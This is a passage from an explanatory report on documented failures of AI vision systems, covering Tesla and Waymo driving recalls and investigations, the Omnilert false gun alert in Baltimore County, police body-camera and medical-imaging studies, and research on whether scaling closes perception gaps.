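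NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2024 into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system works in reduced visibility. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras' view, or it gave no alert until immediately before the collision. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

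FSD first failed to detect what was ahead. Glare or dust can hide the car in front from a camera, and thick fog can hide a pedestrian. But software can still detect that an image is poor. The more serious failure in these crashes was therefore that FSD kept driving as if the road were clear and gave the driver, who was supposed to take over, little or no warning.

Tesla started work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that it has not seen every case, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes.

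On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its Tesla FSD inquiry to an engineering analysis, which is required before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, as Chakraborty (2026) reported in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

NHTSA followed this in July with a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The agency asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, how long it takes to alert the driver, and why a 2024 update had changed one warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considered particularly relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of using only cameras. The title alone doesn't establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Some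 of the other questions concern publicity, including a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, saying that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, several Waymo robotaxis stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it. NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October in response to media reports.

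Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA on 10 December. The robotaxis have a rule against holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, when a robotaxi was correctly waiting for a school bus, the system could classify it as blocking the bus and drive it on to clear the road.

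By this account, the cars recognised the bus well enough to stop for it, but failed in prediction and in planning, which gave moving out of the way priority over staying stopped. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritise staying stopped.

By then, the Austin school district had counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving during student pickup and drop-off times, according to an email to the company from Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked in the email whether Waymo would comply.

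A different kind of failure occurred on 12 January 2026, after the update. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which is based partly on video, describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. The car's software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

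The worker made the immediate error. The software stopped for the right reason and sent the right question, but it still needed a person to answer it, when its own cameras should have been able to show the answer. The NTSB has not published how confident the software was before it sent the question, or what the worker could see. It had not determined a probable cause when it released this account in March. Five other vehicles, all ordinary passenger cars, also passed the bus.

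On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the November 2025 update had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo responded that it had received no citation over a school bus since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

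The fact that most of the incidents came after the update is little evidence of whether it helped. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, and NHTSA opened the query almost a year later. If cars had passed 10 buses in the first two months and 12 in the next ten, most incidents would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had fallen from 5 to 1.2. The actual numbers would settle the question, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total is hidden in the public filing. The later incidents may also have had other causes, such as a remote worker giving the wrong answer, which an update to the software's priorities could not have prevented.

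### Poles, chains, floods and construction zones

Other Waymo recalls concern objects and scenes that a driver would rarely misjudge. In May 2024 one of its cars drove into a utility pole in Phoenix. According to the recall report, such a collision could happen when the software had given a pole a low "damage score", the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the roadway, and the pole stood in the planned path. The car could therefore have detected the pole and still hit it, because the software underestimated the damage a collision would cause.

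In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles because they might hit chains, gates and similar barriers. The vehicles may have failed to detect chains, which are thin and reflect little of a lidar's light. But a system could also detect a chain without treating it as a barrier, since a chain across a driveway has the same shape as one hanging beside it.

The fault behind the May 2026 recall over flooded roads is easier to identify. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it possibly could not cross. The fault was in planning, which did not respond strongly enough to the detected flooding.

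A month later, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving. Since early April, its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs or into lanes where people were working in more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). In the July version of its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

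The words "and/or" leave it unclear whether the software failed to recognise the zone, which would be a fault in classification, or recognised it but gave more weight to avoiding another hazard, which would be a fault in planning. A construction zone is also unusual to recognise because it has no outline of its own. A driver has to understand from the arrangement of separate cones, signs and barriers that a stretch of ordinary-looking road is closed.

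### Injury rates per mile

These cases don't show whether robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers, because that comparison requires the number of crashes per mile driven. Waymo says its cars have driven more than 170 million miles without a driver and have had 13 times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). That is a reduction of about 92%. Waymo's safety chief has claimed 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

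These large differences make it hard to argue from a handful of strange failures that the cars are unsafe overall. But the company made the comparisons itself, and they depend on the human crash rate it chose. Human drivers crash at different rates on city streets and freeways, by day and by night, and in rain and sunshine, so a fair comparison has to use the rate for where and when the robotaxis drove.

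Serious crashes are rare, so the ratio of human to robotaxi crashes is uncertain even after 170 million miles. Suppose human drivers would have had 39 serious crashes over that distance and the robotaxis had 3. The ratio is 13, but a fleet that averages anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes over that distance could easily have 3. The true ratio could then be as low as 4 or as high as 60. Deaths are even rarer, at roughly 1.2 for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, or about 2 over Waymo's distance. A fleet with that same death rate would still have about a 13% chance of driving 170 million miles without a death.

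A crash rate also averages over all of the fleet's driving. A single software release introduced the school-bus fault, which affected thousands of cars within weeks, whereas a human driver's bad habit is limited to that driver. No collision followed, so the fault would not appear in the crash rate. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That would have been a more relevant comparison than injuries, but Waymo's report to NHTSA gives no figures.

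Using a crash rate to judge perception also requires accounting for who caused each crash. Before the death in Tempe, Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber, most often from behind. The total therefore reflects surrounding traffic more than Uber's detectors, although sudden or unnecessary braking by a test vehicle can contribute to a rear-end crash.

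Waymo's figures do not apply to Tesla's FSD. A supervising driver prevents some of the crashes FSD would otherwise have, so a crash rate for FSD measures the driver and the software together. It would be a poor measure of how well the cameras work in glare.

### What the records can establish about cause

The Tempe investigation is the most informative of these cases because the NTSB could line up labels, predictions and actions to a tenth of a second. This timeline shows that the software detected the woman in time but failed to use her movement in its predictions. Investigators would also need the lidar classifier's internal numbers and training data, and laboratory methods such as probes or altered inputs, to explain why the label kept changing.

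The record also comes largely from the companies. Uber supplied the data summary and ran the simulation of its own improved software, and manufacturers write the recall reports that NHTSA publishes. Waymo's report on the school buses describes the behaviour in some detail, but the field for the cause is blank. Cruise left the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA and later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

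The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil lawsuits over an accident. The opening of an NHTSA inquiry establishes even less. In January 2026 the agency opened one, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, after a robotaxi injured a child in Santa Monica. Opening the inquiry does not show that any part of the system failed, because a child can run into the road too late for any driver to stop.

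After a crash, the public often learns only that the system was switched on. Tesla reported that its driver assistance was engaged when a car crossed a highway median and killed a man, but the details are redacted (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the same problem in other federal records. A crash with the system "engaged" could have resulted from a missed object, a bad plan, or a driver who overrode the software at the last moment.

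Investigators also start from failures. Uber's software dropped an object's history whenever its label changed. This must have happened on other drives too, usually without consequences because the object was not about to cross the car's path. Nobody has published how often it happened, so the crash in Tempe shows that the flaw could kill, but not how likely it was to do so on any given mile.

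## Failures recorded in security cameras, police video and medical imaging

Apart from those in vehicles, most vision systems send their output to people instead of acting on it. A gun detector sends a picture to a school's security staff, and a mammography program gives its findings to a radiologist. Any harm depends on both what the software detected and what people do with the output.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

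On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert, a program that searches images from the school district's cameras for guns, flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He and three other football players were eating Doritos while they waited for a lift. Police responded to the alert in at least six cars. Officers, several with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched all four students and found no weapon, according to the students' lawsuit as summarised by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*.

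The alert went out at 7:04 pm, according to the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). By 7:06 the district's safety staff had looked at the picture and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23 and drew their guns, 17 minutes after the safety staff had corrected the visual error.

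The visual error itself is less clear. An Omnilert spokesperson said that lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, who investigated the case, concluded in November 2025 that the bag had not set off the alert. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was at about hip level and held an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. Both accounts could describe the same image, since a detector computes one score from the hand, the item and the light together. Rerunning the detector with one of these changed at a time would show which mattered.

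Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reports that the lawsuit alleges Omnilert's human reviewers also misjudged the image and forwarded the alert. The district's staff saw no gun and cancelled the alert within two minutes. If trained people disagreed about the image, it was probably hard to judge, although reviewers may also be more likely to see a gun after receiving a gun alert.

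The failure to act on the cancellation is better documented. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture on a phone. The inspector general found that someone doing this could easily miss the later message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed it only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year.

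The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed. This is a reasonable description of a system that sends doubtful pictures to people for a decision, but such a design is safe only if a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert. Here a human reviewer corrected the software and a second person then undid the correction, whereas in the Austin school-bus case the remote worker's own answer was wrong.

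The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. The students accuse Omnilert of negligence and the police of an unlawful stop and search. No court has yet ruled on these claims. Besides damages, the students want a court to stop the district from using gun detectors until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff in how to respond.

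The inspector general also found no bias in the alert, reasoning that the software does not use race or gender and analyzes only a moving object. Allen's grandfather still believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general's reasoning is weak, because a detector can make more mistakes about one group than another without using race as an input, for instance if it was trained on few pictures of dark hands in poor light. A single alert cannot show whether the software is biased; that would require comparing false alarm rates for different groups of students. The principal's decision to call the police would need to be examined separately.

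### Rare guns and millions of sightings

The district has had thousands of alerts since it bought the software in 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. Even an excellent detector could produce a figure this low.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a detector examines one million sightings of people a day, which is about 105 for each of the district's 9,500 cameras. It gives a false alarm for one sighting in 100,000. That makes

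1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

false alarms a day, however rarely a gun appears. Now suppose that a gun comes into view once every 100 days and that the detector finds 90% of guns. Over 100 days, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand will be real, even though the detector is right about 99.999% of the sightings without a gun.

The lawsuit says that Omnilert flagged Allen's bag with 90% confidence. A detector computes its confidence score from the image. A score of 90% would mean a 90% chance of a gun only if guns were about as common on school cameras as in the images the developers used to calibrate the score, and those images usually include many guns.

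The number of false alarms also depends on the threshold, the score above which the software sends an alert. The table continues the invented example, with the same network at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Guns detected | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 10 | 0.09% |
| High | 50% | 1 | 0.5% |
| So high that no alert is ever sent | 0% | 0 | No alarms |

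The network processes the images identically in all three rows. The last setting produces no false alarms but is useless. To compare two detectors, a tester has to measure the share of guns each one finds at the same rate of false alarms. This requires many pictures of guns. Real guns are so rare in schools that the tester will probably have to stage the pictures with actors and replicas, which may be easier to detect than a real gun half hidden under a coat.

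Recorded cases include both false alarms and missed guns. On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, police moved students and searched Parkville High School, in the same county, after another Omnilert alert. They found no threat, according to *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun*. In January 2025, Omnilert had failed to detect the gun in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, according to Parker and Pryce in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained*. School officials there said that the attacker had not been close enough to the cameras. An image in which the gun covers only a few pixels may not contain enough information for anyone to recognise it. If the officials are right, the miss had more to do with where the cameras were than with the network, though this distinction hardly matters to parents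 deciding whether the system protects their children.

### Police body-camera footage

Police forces record far more video than anyone can watch, and most US departments delete it after 90 days unless it is part of an investigation. *EgoPolice*, a study presented in September 2026 by researchers from Princeton and the University of Pennsylvania, tested whether AI models could find important events in such footage. The test set, described in Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, consists of 185 hours of public recordings from departments in Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia. Thirty-three students labelled clips of one second, ten seconds or one minute, noting, for example, whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help.

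*EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on these questions, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5VL. On one-minute clips, the most accurate models were right about 77% of the time and the least accurate 11%. The abstract singles out "Weapon Out" as an action that even Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to predict.

The separate result for weapons matters because overall accuracy can hide failures on rare events. If an officer draws a weapon in 2% of clips, a program that labels every clip "no weapon" is 98% accurate but misses every weapon. Olga Russakovsky, who led the research, attributes the models' errors to training on staged, clear and well-lit video, while body-camera footage is blurred, grainy and fast-moving. This explanation, a distribution shift, is plausible, but confirming it would require a comparison with models trained on body-camera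 footage. The researchers did not test the specialised products that police departments already use, and the general models named here date from 2025 or earlier.

In *From Weapons to Events*, a smaller study of newer models, Mustafa and Husain (2026) collected 27 public recordings from British police, totalling 118 minutes. They had four systems list the events in each recording, such as a handcuffing or the use of a Taser, with start and end times. One was their own system, which combines several models, and the other three were general models that process video and sound. They used GPT-5 to convert every system's descriptions into the same 16 event types.

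The detection score was F1, which is 2c/(p + r), where c is the number of correct events, p is the number the system reported and r is the number in the reference list. An event counted as correct if it had the right type and roughly the right time. A separate measure gave the share of reported events that the recording did not support.

| System | F1, all recordings | F1, mostly shouting or crowd noise | Unsupported events |
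|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's system | 63.1% | 49.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6% | 44.9% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0% | 38.2% | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7% | 37.8% | 29.5% |

The unsupported events include more than inventions, because another language model judged them and was instructed to count partly supported, uncertain and duplicate events as unsupported. People who checked 100 of the events counted 25 as unsupported, of which only 15 had no support at all. The model agreed with them on 96 of the 100. As with the gun detector's false alarms, a system can also lower its rate of unsupported events by reporting fewer events, so the last column means little without the F1 scores.

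The sample is too small for a reliable ranking, and only three of the recordings were mostly shouting or crowd noise. News outlets had published 24 of the 27 recordings, so severe and well-known incidents are over-represented, and some models' training data may have included the footage. Even so, the results show that newer systems still report events that cannot be seen or heard in the recordings, which matters if a summary goes into a police file. Mustafa and Husain recommend checking every output that enters a record against the footage.

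Reported results are better for a more limited task, identifying a knife from a photograph. A program that British police already use ranks the pictures in a catalogue of 543 kinds of knife by their similarity to the photograph. With about 125,000 irrelevant pictures mixed in, its mean average precision was 85.7% on moderately difficult photographs and 63.4% on hard ones, many of them from real investigations. This score is higher when the matching pictures are nearer the top of the list. An officer can check a proposed match against the knife itself, which is much easier than checking a description of a struggle. Nobody has measured how often the first match is right in actual police work.

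### Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

The best-known failures in medical imaging come from networks that scored well for the wrong reason. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to one without, so guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from both systems scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same systems but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

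One reason was that about 34% of the Mount Sinai pictures showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH pictures. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH picture has an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell the two sources apart in more than 99.9% of cases, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right.

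A network might be able to identify the hospital without using it to predict pneumonia, so Zech and colleagues also varied how much more common pneumonia was in one hospital's training pictures than in the other's. A large imbalance raised the score on new pictures from the same two hospitals, but not on pictures from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks had learned to use the hospital as a shortcut.

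DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found the same problem in COVID-19 detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Developers had often taken X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one collection and X-rays of patients without it from another. Networks trained this way had an AUC of about 0.99 on X-rays from the same collections but less than 0.8 on X-rays from elsewhere. The pixels that most influenced the answer were often outside the lungs, on text markers or at the edge of the image. Testing at a new hospital does not reveal every shortcut. Very sick patients are often X-rayed in bed, so a network that responds to the patient's position could do fairly well in many hospitals.

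More recent audits have tested models trained on images and text rather than single-purpose networks. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang and colleagues found that such models missed disease in chest X-rays of disadvantaged groups, such as Black women, more often than radiologists did. The models' internal representations also contained a lot of information about the patients' demographics. A probe can't show that the models used this information, but the finding makes a shortcut more plausible.

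In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu and colleagues removed the images from medical test questions and found that leading models, including GPT-5, still often chose the correct answer. Some of the questions could presumably be answered from the patient's history alone, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can read a scan. General models remain well behind on medical images that do have to be read. In the comparison by Rasheed and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored low on microscopy and pathology.

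### A randomised trial of breast screening

A specialist system tested on its intended patients has done much better. In a trial published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. In the other group, a program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, one radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Of the cancers found at or between screenings, radiologists found 80.5% at screening with AI, compared with 73.8% without it.

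These percentages do not fully convey the difference, because each is a share of the cancers that doctors eventually diagnosed in that group, and the totals differed. For every 100 cancers in the group without AI, about 74 were found at screening and 26 later. Later cancers were 12% less common with AI, or about 23. Those 23 made up 19.5% of the cancers in the AI group, so the total there was about 118, of which about 95 were found at screening.

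In a randomized trial, radiologists with AI found nearly 30% more cancers at screening, but only about three fewer per 100 appeared later, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because the women were assigned at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. The trial is strong evidence that the radiologists detected more cancers with AI, but so far it is weaker evidence that this improved women's health.

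The radiologists also called back about 1.5% of the women without cancer in each group, so the extra detections did not come from calling women back more readily. This false alarm rate is 1,500 times that in the invented school example. Yet about three in ten of the women called back with AI had cancer, while fewer than one in a thousand of the school's alarms were real. The proportion was higher in screening because radiologists found cancer in about six of every 1,000 women, whereas a gun appeared in one of every 100 million sightings.

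Unlike the chest X-ray studies, the trial measured outcomes for real patients in ordinary screening, so a shortcut that worked only on the developers' images would have shown up as missed cancers or more false alarms. However, Gommers and colleagues tested one AI system in one country, and its performance could change with other equipment or patients. They also measured radiologists and software together, which is the right comparison for a clinic but doesn't show what the software would have found alone.

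### Which errors become known

On 19 November 2026, a fire-suppression device in a restaurant at the Wanlong ski resort in Hebei, China, sprayed water at an advertising sign with a picture of glowing coals. A video spread quickly, and many viewers concluded that an AI system had mistaken the picture for a fire. The resort said the device had responded to heat from a charcoal stove directly behind the sign, where cooks had just started grilling lamb (Antipov, 2026, *Весь интернет решил, что ИИ принял картинку за огонь*, "The whole internet decided that AI had taken a picture for fire").

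If the resort is right, the picture did not trigger the device, which may not have used machine vision at all. But this explanation comes from the resort, which did not disclose what kind of sensor the device has. Testing the device with the sign covered and the stove lit, then with the sign uncovered and the stove out, would have shown which explanation was correct. The resort instead turned the stove to a different angle. Even by the resort's account, the device could not distinguish a dangerous fire from somebody cooking lunch. That mistake is less amusing than the one in the video and would probably have attracted far less attention.

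Collections of incidents also favour striking stories. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI, generally lists only incidents that somebody has already reported elsewhere. It includes the false alarms at Kenwood and Parkville, two of the thousands of alerts in Baltimore County. If the principal had read the cancellation, the picture of Taki Allen would have been one more alert that staff dismissed within two minutes, even though the detector's error would have been the same. Misses are even less likely to be recorded, because a gun that passes a camera without an alert usually becomes known only if somebody finds or fires it.

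## Studies of whether more data and larger models close the gap

Developers often respond to a reported failure by training a larger model on more images, and many of the systems described above have had several successors. This may be enough if errors keep shrinking as data and model size grow, but developers will have to change some other part of the training or design if the errors level off.

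### Scaling curves

In many experiments, the error falls with the number of training images N roughly as

error = a·N^(−b) + c.

The term a·N^(−b) is the part of the error that more data can remove. The exponent b determines how fast that part shrinks, and a determines its initial size. The constant c is the error that would remain however large N became. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) fits a curve of this form to errors on ImageNet, with the amount of computation in place of N. The constant c is needed in the fit because the errors of the largest networks did not tend towards zero.

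If c is zero, halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data. With b = 0.1, that is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand times as much. Halving the error twice, say from 20% to 5%, takes about a million times as much. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) reports a smaller fitted exponent, 0.03, for training on 5,000 to a million satellite images. At that exponent, halving the removable part of the error would take about ten billion times as many images.

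A small c would support the view that data and scale are enough, at least in principle. If c is large, more images of the same kind will never suffice. Wrong labels in the test, or pictures too blurred for anyone to recognise, can leave errors that no network can remove, so a large c would not show that networks lack understanding.

The value of c also depends on the test. In the invented data set of mugs and bowls, more training pictures of the same kind would reduce the error to zero on similar pictures but leave it at 100% for mugs on cloths. A curve fitted to the errors on similar pictures would not predict the errors on mugs on cloths.

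Small experiments give poor estimates of c. The table shows two invented curves, where the error is in per cent and n is the number of training images in millions.

| Training images | 40·n^(−0.1) | 20·n^(−0.23) + 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 10 million | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 100 million | 25.2 | 26.9 |
| 1 billion | 20.0 | 24.1 |
| 1 trillion | 10.0 | 20.8 |

The first curve has no floor and the second never falls below 20%, but they are easy to confuse if measurements stop at 100 million images. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports this problem in real data. Curves fitted to separate sets of 128 small training runs agreed well near the measurements, but their estimates of c varied widely. Estimates of c become reliable only when the curve has begun to flatten.

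### BlindTest from 2024 to 2026

Tracking results on one fixed test over time avoids the need to extrapolate. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced a suitable test, BlindTest, whose seven tasks use simple shapes on a plain background. The model has to count the times two bent lines cross, interlocking rings like those of the Olympic logo, nested squares, the rows and columns of a grid, and the coloured paths between two stations on a simplified subway map. It also has to determine whether two circles overlap and name the circled letter in a word.

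In tests by Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, four leading models averaged 58%, where guessing would give 24%. The researchers expected people to score 100% but reported no measured human score. The models scored 87% at judging whether two circles overlapped, but only 31% at counting interlocking pentagons, where guessing would give 20%. Most models improved when the shapes were further apart, some to nearly 100%, so they could recognise the shapes but had trouble when they were close together.

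Qwen, the group at the Chinese company Alibaba that develops the models of that name, has published later BlindTest scores.

| Model | Year | BlindTest score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2024 | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 50.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 58.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 77.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2025 | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2025 | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 85.5% |
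| Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 | 96.9% |

The Qwen3.5 series first came out in February 2026, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 could score at most about three points higher than Qwen3.5 on BlindTest, so the test can hardly distinguish the best models of late 2026.

Model size doesn't explain the last jump in scores, because three Qwen3.5 models all scored about 97% despite being much smaller than Qwen3-VL-235B, which has 235 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Qwen had changed several other things, including how it combined images with text in training and how much it used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The newer models also generate reasoning before they answer, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the jump, since the two reasoning models that Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested did no better than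 ordinary ones. Another possibility is that the training data included pictures similar to those in BlindTest, whose code is public.

Newer tests suggest that closely spaced lines are still a problem. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to follow one of several wires that never cross and list the coloured dots along it. Gemini 3 Flash got 76.7% of the wires completely right and GPT-5.4 got 51.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 85.5% on BlindTest, got only 12.5%. About half the errors were jumps to a neighbouring wire.

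Hong and colleagues then drew a single spiral with eight dots and wound it more and more tightly without changing its length. People's accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.6%, while GPT-5.4's fell from 94.7% to 20.3%. Doubling the resolution of the pictures did not substantially restore the model's accuracy. Real tangles add a further difficulty because their lines cross themselves. Petrova, Chen and Soljačić (2026) found in *TraversalBench* that these crossings cause most of the trouble.

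Scores on older tests can rise faster than the ability the tests are meant to measure. In *SABRE* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash scored between 60% and 90% on five older tests of whether a model reports what is visible or what it expects, but 22.3% on a newly generated one. One of the older tests was Vo and colleagues' set of altered pictures, such as the five-legged dog. Five leading models averaged 17% on it in 2025, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3%. The makers of the new test designed its pictures to expose blind spots, which explains part of the lower score.

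### Image descriptions since 2017

In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein compared nine models released between 2017 and 2025 on 100 everyday photographs and 100 film stills of complicated social situations. Twenty people described each picture, and others chose the best description. They scored each model by how close its description was in meaning to the chosen one. One still shows a nurse vaccinating a boy who is laughing and yelping with pain. The 2017 model mentioned only a boy in a baseball hat and a man, while a 2024 model described the injection.

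On the film stills, the four oldest models did worse than the lowest-ranked human descriptions, and the five newer ones did almost as well as the best. The films could have been in the newer models' training data, so Murlidaran and Eckstein repeated the comparison with 100 unpublished pictures and got similar results.

Murlidaran and Eckstein also classified the mistakes. The newer models rarely missed, misidentified or invented an important object, or left out one they had recognised, although Gemini mistook a wall lamp for a second gun. One remaining difference was that when the researchers covered a third of a picture at a time, the part that most affected the model's description was sometimes not the part that most affected people's. This measure is crude because each comparison rests on only three covered versions of a picture.

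The newer models have improved at describing what is happening in a scene. But the models had to describe the scene in one sentence and leave out objects that did not help explain it, so a model could do well without being able to count those objects or trace their outlines. The comparison also can't show what caused the improvement, because the newer models differ from the older ones in data, size, design and training objective.

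### More pictures or more kinds of picture

A network that does better on new kinds of picture may simply be better at everything. In 2020 Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed a measure that takes this into account. They observed that a network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures usually predicts its accuracy on other collections, with the results for many networks lying close to one line. Effective robustness is the distance above that line:

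effective robustness = accuracy on the new pictures − accuracy that the line predicts.

Suppose the line predicts that networks scoring 75% on the ordinary test will score 55% on the new pictures, and that those scoring 83% will score 65%. A network that improves from 75% to 83% on the ordinary test and from 55% to 65% on the new pictures has become more accurate, but its effective robustness is still zero because it still matches the line. A network that scores 75% on the ordinary test and 70% on the new pictures has an effective robustness of 15 points, because it scores 15 points more than the line predicts. Taori and colleagues found little effective robustness among some 200 networks, and most of it was in networks trained on larger and more varied data.

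CLIP was far more robust to changes in the images than its accuracy on ImageNet would predict. It differed from ordinary classifiers in the number and variety of its training images, its use of captions and its training objective. Alex Fang and colleagues varied these one at a time in 2022 and concluded that the variety of the images explained most of CLIP's robustness. Training on ImageNet pictures with captions instead of labels did not make a network noticeably more robust.

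Variety may help mainly because a varied collection is more likely to contain pictures like those in the test. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found that CLIP's accuracy correlates with the similarity between its training and test pictures. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) removed the 50 million pictures most similar to their tests from a collection of 200 million, and the accuracy of a CLIP model trained on the rest fell considerably. Some of CLIP's effective robustness may therefore be due only to the similarity between the supposedly new test pictures and its training pictures.

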